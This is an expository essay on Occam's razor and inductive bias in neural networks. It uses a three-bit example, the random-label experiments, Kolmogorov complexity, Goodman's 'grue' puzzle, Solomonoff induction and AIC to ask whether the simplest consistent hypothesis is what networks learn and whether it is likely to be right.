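# Occam's razor and neural networks: which function is chosen where the training data do not decide

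## How training data leave a decision boundary open

Occam's razor, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. It is relevant to machine learning because a learning program sees a limited number of examples and must then give answers for inputs it has never seen. Many rules fit the examples but give different answers for other inputs, so something other than the examples has to determine which rule the program learns. A common view is that the simplest rule is the right one to pick, and that artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI systems, tend to learn it without being explicitly instructed to.

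### Basic terms

The usual setting is classification. An input is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and a label is the category it belongs to. A training set is a finite collection of inputs with their labels. A hypothesis, also called a function, is a rule that assigns a label to every possible input, including those outside the training set. A hypothesis is consistent if it gives the right label on every training example.

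*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a shopper who wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones by colour, scored from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and softness, scored from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy). Every mango is then a point in a square. A hypothesis divides the square into a "good" part and a "bad" part, and the line between them is the decision boundary. The mangoes the shopper has already eaten fix the label at a handful of points, and any curve that separates the good ones from the bad ones is consistent with those labels. For photographs, the boundary is a surface in a space of thousands of dimensions, and many different surfaces likewise fit the training data.

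A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable quantities, called parameters or weights. Each setting of the parameters makes the network compute one particular hypothesis, and training is the search for a good setting. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It starts from random parameters θ, takes a small batch of training examples, measures the error L on that batch, and changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

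θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η is a small step size. The procedure repeats this step many times with fresh batches. The formula uses only inputs from the training set, yet the finished network also produces an output for every input outside it.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit the training data. In a neural network, it can come from the layout of the connections, the distribution of the starting parameters, the update rule, or a penalty the designer adds. One form is simplicity bias, which *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes as a tendency to prefer simple functions even before training.

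### An example with three bits

A small example shows how much the training set can leave open. The inputs are the eight strings of three bits, x1, x2 and x3. In the training set, 000 and 001 have label 0, and 110 and 111 have label 1. The table gives the outputs of four functions consistent with these labels.

| Input | Training label | x1 | x2 | x1 and x2 | x1 or x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
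| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the four unseen inputs can take either label, so 2^4 = 16 functions fit the data. Some of them are more complicated than the ones in the table, such as "copy x1 when x3 is 0, and copy x2 when x3 is 1".

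Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, state that with n possible inputs, k possible labels and m training examples, k^(n−m) functions are consistent with the training data, and exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give each label at any unseen input. In the three-bit case, eight consistent functions give 0 and eight give 1 at every unseen input. A learner that treats all consistent functions as equally likely has therefore learned nothing about the other inputs. This is the simplest of the no-free-lunch theorems.

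The learner needs a preference that the training data do not supply. Suppose it prefers functions that ignore x3, since that bit made no difference in training. Four of the 16 functions qualify, the ones in the table, and they still split two against two at every unseen input. If the learner also prefers rules that mention a single bit, only "x1" and "x2" remain, and these give opposite answers on all four unseen inputs. A preference for short rules cannot choose between them, because they are equally short in any notation that treats the bits alike.

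If the training set also contained 100 with label 1, "x2" would no longer fit, and "x1" would be the only single-bit rule left. The preference for short rules would then determine the labels of the remaining three inputs. The data alone would still determine none of these labels, because eight functions would still fit.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained networks on functions of seven bits, which have 128 possible inputs. When the training set covers 64 of these inputs, 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) fit the data. For comparison, the researchers also tested a learner that picks one of these functions uniformly at random. Its answers on the other 64 inputs were no better than chance.

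### Three kinds of unconstrained region

An unconstrained region is a set of inputs on which consistent hypotheses disagree. Such regions come about in three ways, and the remedies differ.

The first kind is a gap between training points. If one mango was good at softness 0.6 and another of the same colour was bad at 0.8, the boundary may cross anywhere between them. More examples from the same market will narrow the gap. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) used three training regimes to fit two classes of points in a plane with a network of 30 hidden units, just about enough to separate the classes perfectly. All three trained networks got every training point right, but their boundaries differed somewhat even inside the area that the points span.

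The second kind of input lies outside the range of the data. The shopper who has only bought hard mangoes has no evidence about mushy ones, and buying more hard ones will not provide any. It is hard to say exactly where the range ends, but a popular criterion is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. A prediction counts as interpolation inside the hull and extrapolation outside it. The term "interpolating function" usually has a different meaning, a function that fits every training example. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that in any dataset with more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside the hull. Yousefzadeh found that every test image in two standard collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, lay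 outside the hull of its training set.

But those test images are of an ordinary sort that networks classify well. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image lay about 3,500 units from the hull, whose diameter is 13,621, and random points in the same space lie much farther out. Being outside the hull is therefore a poor guide to whether a network will classify an input badly. A better, though less sharp, distinction is between inputs that the training distribution (the source of the examples) could have produced and inputs that it could not. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a new photograph of a cat belongs to the first group and a handwritten digit to the second. Yousefzadeh notes that such a network may confidently label the digit a cat.

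The third kind consists of new combinations of features that always occurred together in training. In the three-bit example, all four unseen inputs are of this kind. Each bit takes both values in the training set, so no single bit is out of range, but x1 and x2 are always equal in training and differ in every unseen input. Similarly, if every brown mango in the market is soft and every green one is hard, the shopper cannot know whether colour or softness matters, and can only guess about a green, soft mango.

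More data from the same source do not help here, and the usual test, which uses held-out examples from the training distribution, does not reveal the problem. If that distribution only produces inputs with x1 equal to x2, all 16 consistent functions score 100% on the held-out examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. They found that models with equal held-out accuracy behaved differently on tests designed to probe them in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Changing the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, was enough to produce the difference.

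D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data favour the wrong cue. In one study they cite, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks carried information that the picture of the skin might lack, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse in training. When the problem is underspecified, the data favour neither cue, and inductive bias alone determines which one the network uses. Unlike x1 and x2, competing cues often differ in complexity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that face a simple but unreliable cue alongside a complex feature, so a bias towards simplicity can influence which one they use.

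### Networks that fit random labels

Classical learning theory explains good predictions roughly by the limited range of functions a learner can represent. When a learner's class of hypotheses has low capacity, meaning that it cannot fit arbitrary labels, its error on the training set is a reliable guide to its error on new inputs. If real networks could represent only a few well-chosen functions, fitting the training data would also determine their predictions on other inputs.

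Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this hope directly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. They kept the images, the networks and the SGD settings the same. Because the random labels have no relation to the images, a network can succeed on the training set only by memorizing each image's label. The figures below are accuracies in percent, measured without explicit methods for preventing overfitting.

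| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

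The first two are convolutional networks, a design made for images, and the other two are plain layered networks. All four fitted the random labels almost perfectly, while their test accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. Training took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted training sets in which random noise replaced the images. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without retuning. But AlexNet no longer converged on the random labels when trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

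A theorem in the same paper makes the result less surprising. A network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n distinct inputs with d numbers each. The construction first projects the inputs to distinct positions on a line. It then places one hidden unit just before each point, and each unit outputs zero for all points to its left. The output at the first point depends only on the first unit, so that unit's weight sets the first label. The output at the second point depends on the first two units, and the first weight is already fixed, so the second weight sets the second label. The remaining weights set the other labels in the same way. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images used in the experiments, 2n + d is about 102,000, less than a tenth of the number of weights in the smallest network in the table.

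The same network, with the same capacity, reached 85.75% accuracy on the test images in one half of the table and 9.78% in the other, so capacity cannot account for the good result. The theorem also implies that a network of modest size can fit the training set together with the 10,000 test images when the test images are given deliberately wrong labels. The resulting function is consistent with the true training data and wrong on every test image. Both good and terrible hypotheses therefore fit the training data, but SGD, given the true labels, ended up near the good ones.

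Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the experiment is also evidence against the idea that SGD reaches only a small and simple part of what a network can represent, because SGD itself found the functions that fit random labels. Weight decay and random cropping of the images explain little either, since the small Inception network scored 89.05% with them, only about three points more than without them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no one had yet found a precise measure by which such enormous models count as simple.

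Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disputes how much of this is new. He reproduces the behaviour with a polynomial of degree 150 whose higher powers are penalised more steeply. It fits smooth data with a smooth curve, because the low powers suffice, but can still fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method that places probabilities directly on functions, also fits CIFAR-10 with partly scrambled labels and predicts reasonably well. These examples seem to show that the puzzle is not special to neural networks. The polynomial's behaviour is explained by a known preference among the functions consistent with the data, which Wilson built in by hand. Nobody specified the preference for neural networks, so researchers have to find out what it is.

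### Two claims about the simplest hypothesis

The most popular answer is simplicity, which involves two claims that need separate evidence. The normative claim is that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the training data, because it is more likely to be right on new inputs. The descriptive claim is that trained networks settle on the simplest consistent hypothesis, or one nearly as simple. Wilson holds versions of both. He recommends a flexible set of hypotheses with a bias towards simple ones as a general recipe for building learners, and he argues that large networks already have such a bias. The descriptive claim is common in recent work. Mingard and colleagues argue that networks have a built-in Occam's razor, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes a distribution over functions "sharply skewed toward simple" predictors.

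Either claim could hold without the other. A network might reliably find the simplest rule in a domain where that rule is wrong, or simple rules might be the best bet while networks tend to learn complicated ones. The claims would explain why networks predict well only if both held, and Sterkenburg and colleagues complain that arguments often rely on the word "simplicity" to get from the second claim to the first.

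It would be evidence against the normative claim if, on a broad class of real tasks, the simplest hypothesis consistent with the training data predicted new inputs worse than a more complex consistent one that a learner could have picked without seeing the answers. It would be enough evidence against the descriptive claim if ordinary networks regularly settled on a complicated function when a much simpler one fit the same training set. Both tests need a measure of simplicity fixed in advance, because anyone free to choose it afterwards could pick one that makes the winning function simple.

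## What "simplest" means, and why it depends on a language

Testing these claims requires a measure of simplicity, and there are several. The reason for preferring simplicity also matters. In 1999 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos distinguished two principles, both called Occam's razor. The first treats simplicity as a goal in itself, chiefly because people understand simple models more easily, and Domingos thought it essentially correct. The second holds that simpler models predict more accurately, and he considered it false as a universal principle. The normative claim is about accuracy, so it does not matter here whether a person finds a function easy to understand.

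Philosophers also distinguish elegance, roughly how concise a theory is, from parsimony, how few kinds of thing it assumes exist. Parsimony is easier to define, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the measures in machine learning mostly resemble elegance.

### The measures and how they disagree

The most direct measure of simplicity is formula length, counted here as the number of times variables occur in the formula. In a language with the symbols x1, x2, x3, "and", "or" and "not", "x1" has length 1 and "x1 and x2" has length 2. The rule "copy x1 when x3 is 0, and copy x2 when x3 is 1" becomes "(x1 and not x3) or (x2 and x3)", which has length 4. "x1 differs from x2" also has length 4, but it would have length 2 if the language had a symbol for "differs from".

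Kolmogorov complexity extends the idea from formulas to programs. Let U be a universal machine, which can simulate any other computer. The complexity K_U(s) of a string s is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print s. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. Most strings have no short program. There are fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one in 2^k of the n-bit strings have a program that short. We can apply the measure to a function by listing its outputs in a fixed order of inputs. In the order 000, 001, 010 and so on, "x1" becomes 00001111.

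No program can compute K_U for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with complexity above a million bits. That string would then have a program shorter than a million bits, which contradicts its complexity.

Researchers therefore use computable stand-ins, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is the number of pieces a compression method cuts a string into. The method starts from the left, cuts off the shortest piece that does not also occur from an earlier starting point, and repeats this until the string ends, so the last piece may be a repeat. The string for "x1", 00001111, splits into three pieces, 0 | 0001 | 111. The string for "x2", 00110011, splits into four, 0 | 01 | 10 | 011. The two rules differ only in which bit they copy. Their counts differ because x2 alternates faster than x1 in the list of inputs, and the counts would swap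 if the list put x2 first.

Minimum description length adds the cost of the data:

total length = L(H) + L(D | H)

Here L(H) is the length of the hypothesis H, and L(D | H) is the length of the training labels D for someone who already knows H. Suppose a 30-bit rule gets 10 of 1,000 training labels wrong, while a 200-bit rule gets them all right. Stating the number of exceptions takes about 10 bits, and identifying them takes about 78. The total for the short rule is about 118 bits, which is less than 200, so the short rule is preferred despite its errors. L(D | H) is zero for every hypothesis consistent with the data, so among those the shortest is preferred.

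People often measure the simplicity of a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, by counting them. A straight line has two and a parabola has three. Another measure is the norm, the size of the parameter vector. These two measures can conflict. Suppose a classifier computes the score w1x1 + w2x2 − 1 and answers 1 when the score is positive. In the three-bit example, where x1 and x2 are equal throughout training, the training scores are −1 and 1 whenever the weights add to 2. The weights (2, 0) compute "x1" with one nonzero parameter. The weights (1, 1) use two parameters but have a smaller Euclidean norm, about 1.41 instead of 2. They give a score of 0 on all four unseen inputs, which places those inputs on the decision boundary.

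Smoothness describes how gradually a function's output changes with its input. One way to measure it is to write the function as a sum of waves and see how much of it is high-frequency. The function sin(1000x) has a very short formula but is far from smooth, while a slowly changing curve with twenty arbitrary coefficients is smooth but takes longer to write down. There are other notions of smoothness, and the principle that Sterkenburg and colleagues quote from the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin doesn't specify which to use. It recommends the smoothest function that fits the data "according to some notion of functional smoothness".

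Functions of bits have a similar measure, called sensitivity. It is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For "x1" the average is 1, because only the first bit affects the output. The table compares several functions of three bits. The last one does not fit the training labels and is there for contrast.

| Function | Outputs from 000 to 111 | Variables in an and/or/not formula | Lempel-Ziv pieces | Average sensitivity |
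|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 00001111 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| x2 | 00110011 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 00000011 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| x1 or x2 | 00111111 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| x1 if x3 is 0, otherwise x2 | 00011011 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 1 if the number of ones is odd | 01101001 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

"x2" is simpler than "x1 and x2" by formula length, more complex by Lempel-Ziv complexity, and equally complex by sensitivity. The disagreements can be much larger with more bits. A short program can compute whether the number of ones in a 20-bit input is odd, but flipping any bit changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is 20, the highest possible. A function with random outputs has an average sensitivity of about 10, and its shortest program will almost certainly be about a million bits long. The odd-or-even rule is therefore far simpler than the random function by Kolmogorov complexity, but about twice as complex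 by sensitivity.

### One parameter can fit any labels

Parameter count is probably the most familiar of these measures, but it can be badly misleading about flexibility. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of functions. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points 0 or 1, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Straight lines in a plane can shatter three points that form a triangle but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3.

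Now consider the functions sin(ax), with the single parameter a, and let the label be 1 where the sine is positive and 0 where it is negative. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite this family, an example of Vapnik's, because its VC dimension is infinite. To see why, take the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and suppose we want the labels 0, 1 and 0. The value a = 1011π produces them:

- At 0.1 the angle is 101.1π. Whole turns of 2π make no difference, so this is equivalent to 1.1π, where the sine is negative.
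- At 0.01 the angle is 10.11π, equivalent to 0.11π, where the sine is positive.
- At 0.001 the angle is 1.011π, where the sine is negative.

The digits of 1011 store the labels. A 1 in the tens place sets the first label to 0, a 0 in the hundreds place sets the second to 1, and a 1 in the thousands place sets the third to 0. The final 1 only keeps the angles away from zero. With more digits, the same method can give any labels to any number of points spaced this way. One parameter is enough because a real number can have any number of digits. Description length, unlike the parameter count, grows with the number of labels, because a needs another digit for each one.

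Flexibility is easy to miss when looking at one function at a time. In a Caltech lecture on machine learning, Abu-Mostafa describes someone who receives letters that correctly predict a football result five weeks in a row, and then an offer of another prediction for $50. The sender wrote to 32 people and gave each a different one of the 2^5 possible sequences of results, so one of them was bound to see a perfect record. That person's letters look impressive only to someone who doesn't know about the other 31 sets.

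Conversely, a class can be inflexible even if each of its members is complicated. A class of two functions with random outputs on 20-bit inputs has a VC dimension of at most 1, because shattering two points would take four functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that capacity is a more robust notion than the simplicity of individual functions because it does not depend on how anyone writes the functions down. But the capacity of a class gives no reason to prefer one member over another, so it cannot help choose among the 16 consistent functions in the three-bit example, which all belong to the class of functions of three bits.

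### The invariance theorem

Kolmogorov complexity seems to have the best claim to be objective, because of a result known as the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string s,

|K_U(s) − K_V(s)| ≤ c

The constant c depends on the two machines but not on s. To prove this, we write an interpreter for V's programs in U's language and put it in front of the shortest V program for s. The combined program makes U print s, so K_U(s) is at most K_V(s) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with the machines exchanged, so c can be the length of the longer interpreter.

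For long strings, the theorem guarantees that the two complexities differ little relative to the string's length. If c is 10,000 bits, they differ by at most 0.01 per bit on a string of a million bits, and by at most 0.00001 per bit on a string of a billion. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes this as the precise sense in which the choice of machine is inconsequential, because for any two fixed machines the complexities per symbol converge as the sequence grows.

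For a fixed string, however, Sterkenburg points out that a change of machine can alter the complexity by any amount. Given a string f, we can modify U so that the single-bit program 0 prints f, and any program starting with 1 runs the rest on U as before. The new machine is still universal. The complexity of f is now one bit, however long its shortest program was before, and no other string has become more than one bit longer to describe. The invariance theorem still holds, with a constant large enough to cover the change in f.

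*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) proves more generally that, for any finite data and any ordering of a finite set of hypotheses consistent with them, some universal language ranks the hypotheses by length in that order. The functions in neural network experiments are often small enough for the choice of language to matter. A function of seven bits has a table of only 128 output bits, while an interpreter for one everyday programming language written in another is usually far longer, so the invariance theorem gives no useful guarantee.

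Muhlstein also explains why a learner's initial preference often stops mattering. Suppose a learner gives each hypothesis a starting probability proportional to 2^(−length), a scheme related to Solomonoff induction, which the next section covers. A language that makes a false hypothesis 100 bits shorter gives it an advantage by a factor of 2^100, about 10^30, but that advantage disappears as soon as an observation contradicts the hypothesis.

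But this requires an observation that can distinguish the hypotheses. If the source in the three-bit example only produces inputs with x1 equal to x2, the data never change the ratio of the probabilities of "x1" and "x2" from its initial value, which depends on the language. More data make the choice of language harmless in the gaps between training points, but may never do so for combinations of features that the training distribution does not produce.

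### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem for ordinary language in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald examined so far has been green, and we conclude that all emeralds are green. Goodman defined a new word, "grue", which applies to things examined before some time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Before t, every examined emerald is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well, but that rule predicts that emeralds examined later will be blue.

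The definition of "grue" does not require emeralds to change colour at t, though readers sometimes think it does. A grue emerald that nobody examines before t is blue all along. Goodman was arguing against the idea that the logical form of an inference makes it good. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains that "grue" is a counterexample to the claim that any generalization gains support from its instances.

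The length of a definition favours "green" over "grue" only if we have already decided which words are basic. If "green" and "blue" are basic, the definition of "grue" has to include a date. Goodman's reply introduces a second word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to all other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so in their language the definition of "green" includes the date.

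### The same tie in two codings

The same problem arises in the three-bit example. Suppose we replace x2 with a new bit u, which is 1 when x1 and x2 differ and 0 when they are equal. The new inputs x1, u and x3 carry the same information as the old ones, because x2 is 1 exactly when x1 and u differ. We could also take u and x2 as the basic bits and recover x1 from them.

| Basic bits (besides x3) | The function x1 | The function x2 |
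|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | x1 | x2 |
| x1 and u | x1 | x1 differs from u |
| x2 and u | x2 differs from u | x2 |

In the first coding the functions tie, as before. In the second, x1 is a single symbol and x2 needs a formula, so a learner that prefers short formulas will choose x1. In the third it will choose x2. The training examples, their labels and the 16 consistent functions are the same in all three codings, but the learner's answers under the second and third are opposite on all four unseen inputs.

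This example has the same structure as "grue". If x1 is 1 for green and 0 for blue, and u is 0 for emeralds examined before t and 1 for all others, then x2 is 1 exactly when the emerald is grue. Every training input has u = 0, just as every emerald in the evidence was examined before t.

Other measures also change with the coding. In the second coding, the function x2 has an average sensitivity of 2, because flipping either x1 or u changes its value, while the function x1 still has an average sensitivity of 1.

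### Attempts to single out a language

If some languages are better than others, a preference for short descriptions in those languages might still be well founded. Goodman proposed judging predicates by how entrenched they are, meaning how often people have used them to make predictions from past cases. "Green" has a long record of such use and "grue" has none, so we should extend "green" to new cases. This is a fair description of what people do, but by the same rule a community that had always used "grue" should extend "grue" instead. The rule also can't decide between candidates that are equally familiar, like the colour and softness of a mango, or between those with no history, like the bits x1 and x2.

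The philosopher John Norton argues that the symmetry between "green" and "grue" holds only in contrived cases, where we imagine a world with almost no facts other than the colours of emeralds or rewrite all of science in grue-like terms. In a realistic setting, he argues, other facts break the symmetry. This seems right about emeralds, since we know a good deal about minerals and light. The shopper with the mangoes might likewise know that fruit softens as it ripens. But a network trained from scratch has no such knowledge outside its data and design, and the three-bit example is the kind of impoverished world Norton has in mind. He also holds that two perfectly symmetrical descriptions report the same facts, or differ in a way nobody can express. This does not apply to x1 and x2, because the label of the input 100 would distinguish them.

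The philosopher David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, whatever language we speak. Things that share a natural property, such as mass or electric charge, really resemble each other, while things that are merely grue may not. The right language would have basic terms for the natural properties. Even if this is true, it is hard to apply to neural networks, because most of their inputs, such as the brightness of the pixel in row 12, column 7, are poor candidates for natural properties. Someone who did know which properties were natural in some domain would be using knowledge about that domain, rather than brevity, to break the tie.

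A more technical reply is to insist on a small universal machine. The modified machine that printed f from a single bit had to contain f, so it is large if f is long. But the size of a machine also depends on the language used to describe it. Muhlstein proves that no universal language is simplest in an absolute sense. Whichever language we start from comes out as the simplest, because describing any other language in it takes extra symbols. The reply is still partly right. If one hypothesis is a million bits shorter than another in an everyday programming language, it will also be shorter in any other language with a reasonably short interpreter. But the gap between "x1" and "x1 differs from u" is only a couple of symbols, so switching languages could easily reverse their order.

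The remaining option is to take the description language from the learner itself. A network has a definite list of inputs, pattern of connections and distribution of starting parameters. Together these make some functions easy to represent and others hard, which is all we need from a description language. Researchers can then investigate simplicity by experiment.

The classifier with the score w1x1 + w2x2 − 1 shows how much the input format can matter, since even a change of units can decide which function it computes. Suppose it always takes the weights of smallest norm that give the training inputs scores of −1 and 1. With x1 and x2 as inputs, those weights were (1, 1), and the classifier was undecided on the unseen inputs. With x1 and u as inputs, the weights are (2, 0), and it computes "x1". If the inputs are x1 and x2 again, but x2 is recorded as 0 or 10 instead of 0 or 1, as if in smaller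 units, the smallest weights become about (0.02, 0.2), because a small weight on x2 now has a large effect. The score is then about −0.98 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and about 0.98 at x1 = 0 and x2 = 10, so the classifier computes "x2".

The pattern of connections matters in a similar way. A plain layered network with independently drawn starting weights has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so it would learn about equally well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way. A convolutional network looks at small patches of adjacent pixels, so "next to" is in effect one of its basic terms, and shuffling would separate those neighbours. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the convolutional networks did much better on the test images than the plain ones.

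This approach has two problems. The first is that if "simple" just means "easy for this network", the claim that networks tend to learn simple functions becomes close to true by definition. To avoid that, researchers have to define a measure of simplicity without reference to the network, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity with a fixed order of inputs, and check whether the functions the network tends to learn are simple by that measure. The second problem is that a network's language isn't neutral. It comes from engineers who chose the sensors, units and connections, often because those choices had worked on similar problems before. A function's shortness in this language is a reason to believe its predictions only to the extent that the language suits the task.

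## Whether simpler hypotheses are more likely to be right

Even after we have settled on a description language, we need a reason to expect its shortest consistent hypothesis to be right about inputs that nobody has checked. This is a version of a problem that the philosopher David Hume raised in 1748. People expect the patterns they have observed to continue, but they can't justify this by pointing out that such expectations have usually come true, because that assumes this pattern will continue too. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe the challenge as justifying inductive reasoning without circularly relying on it.

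Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, adds a difficulty specific to Occam's razor, which is that the razor favors the simplest theory whether the truth is simple or complex. An instrument can only indicate what it responds to, so Kelly compares the razor to a thermometer with no mercury in it.

One popular defence of simpler hypotheses uses Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Suppose a simple theory S can be true in one way and a complex theory C in ten ways. We give each theory a prior probability of 1/2, so each version of C gets 1/20. The evidence then rules out everything except S and one version of C, both of which fit it perfectly. S is now ten times as probable as the surviving version of C, although we seemed to start out neutral. Kelly objects that being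 neutral between the two theories meant favouring S over each of the ten versions of C. If we instead give all eleven possibilities a prior of 1/11, S and the surviving version of C end up equally probable. The preference for S therefore comes entirely from the prior.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that was supposed to suit any subject. The task is to predict the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far. Take a universal machine U and feed it random bits as its program, as if from a fair coin. The prior probability of a string y is the probability that the output begins with y:

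M(y) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum is over all programs p that make U print an output beginning with y, except those whose opening part is already enough to do so. The length of p in bits is |p|. A 10-bit program adds 1/1,024 to the sum and a 20-bit program adds about a millionth, so strings with short programs get high probabilities. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(y1)/M(y), where y1 is y followed by a 1.

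If the sequence comes from any source whose probabilities a program could compute, this method's predictions converge to the source's true probabilities, except on a set of sequences with total probability zero. They converge because M behaves like a weighted mixture of all such sources. Each source μ has some positive weight w, and M(y) is at least w·μ(y) for every string y. If we score a predictor by adding up −log2 of the probability it gave to each bit that occurred, M's total exceeds the total for someone who knew μ by at most log2(1/w), however long the sequence is. For a source with weight 2^(−100), the excess is at most 100 bits, or an average of at most 0.0001 bits per prediction over a million predictions. Li and Vitányi suggest in a standard textbook that Solomonoff's approach may give a satisfactory solution to the problem of induction.

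The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already shown in 1963, while criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a logic of induction, that no program can converge to the right predictions on every computable sequence of bits. Given any prediction program, we can build a sequence on which it fails. At each step, we run the program on the bits so far and choose as the next bit the one it gives the lower probability (either will do if they are equally likely). This procedure makes the sequence computable, but the program never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so it does not converge. The argument does not apply to Solomonoff's predictor, but only because no program can compute its predictions. Every program that approximates it fails on some computable sequence.

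Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity has much to do with the guarantee. The convergence proof requires every computable source to have a positive weight, but it does not matter which sources have the larger weights. We could give the largest weight to the millionth program on some list and the predictions would still converge. We could also feed U from a biased coin, so that a program's length no longer determines its contribution, and get exactly the same collection of priors. The theorem therefore supports considering many hypotheses, but gives little reason to rank them by length. A larger weight does reduce the loss along the way, but the choice of U determines which sources get the larger weights, and the invariance theorem does not remove this dependence for any particular finite sequence.

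The assumption that the source is computable is a claim about the world. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that, as far as he knew, the computational limits of statisticians do not apply to nature.

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes a "principle of nomic simplicity", which holds that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. He accepts that nobody can justify the principle by appeal to anything more basic. But he argues that we need some fundamental principle to reason inductively at all, and that this one is a good candidate because it accounts for much of how physicists reason.

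Sterkenburg and colleagues consider the related idea that machine learning works because the world is simple, and they find it too strong to be credible when stated so generally. They also object to using the success of machine learning as evidence for the idea, since the idea was supposed to explain that success. There is another gap between Chen's principle and neural networks, because simple fundamental laws do not imply that the function from pixel values to the label "cat" is simple. That function also depends on the history of cats, cameras and human language.

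### Better predictions and fewer changes of mind

Some defenders of the razor give up the claim that simple theories are likely to be true, and argue instead that preferring them is a good policy. In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober made a case of this kind using a statistical score, the Akaike information criterion (AIC). Let T be a model with n adjustable parameters, E the data, and θ̂ the parameter values that make the data most probable. In the form that Kelly gives, the score is

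AIC(T) = log P(E | T, θ̂) − n

and we choose the model with the highest score. If a parabola raises the log-probability of the data by only 0.6 compared with a straight line, the line wins, because the extra parameter costs 1. The penalty corrects for a kind of flattery. Parameters that we adjust to fit the data also fit some of its random noise, so the model looks better on the old data than it will on new data. Subtracting n removes this advantage on average.

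Kelly accepts that the argument gives a principled reason to avoid needless parameters when the aim is prediction, but he objects that it has nothing to do with finding the true theory. Even if we knew the correct form of a complex theory, we might predict better with a false but simpler one, because we would have too little data to estimate all the parameters of the true one. AIC does not reliably find the truth when it is simple, either. If two averages are both exactly zero, AIC does not converge to that answer, however much data we collect.

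Kelly's complaint is not decisive here, because prediction is what matters when choosing among functions that fit the same training set. But AIC compares models with different numbers of parameters. All settings of a given network's weights have the same number of parameters, so those that fit the data equally well get the same score. AIC also applies only to new data from the same source, so it cannot help with combinations of features that the source never produces.

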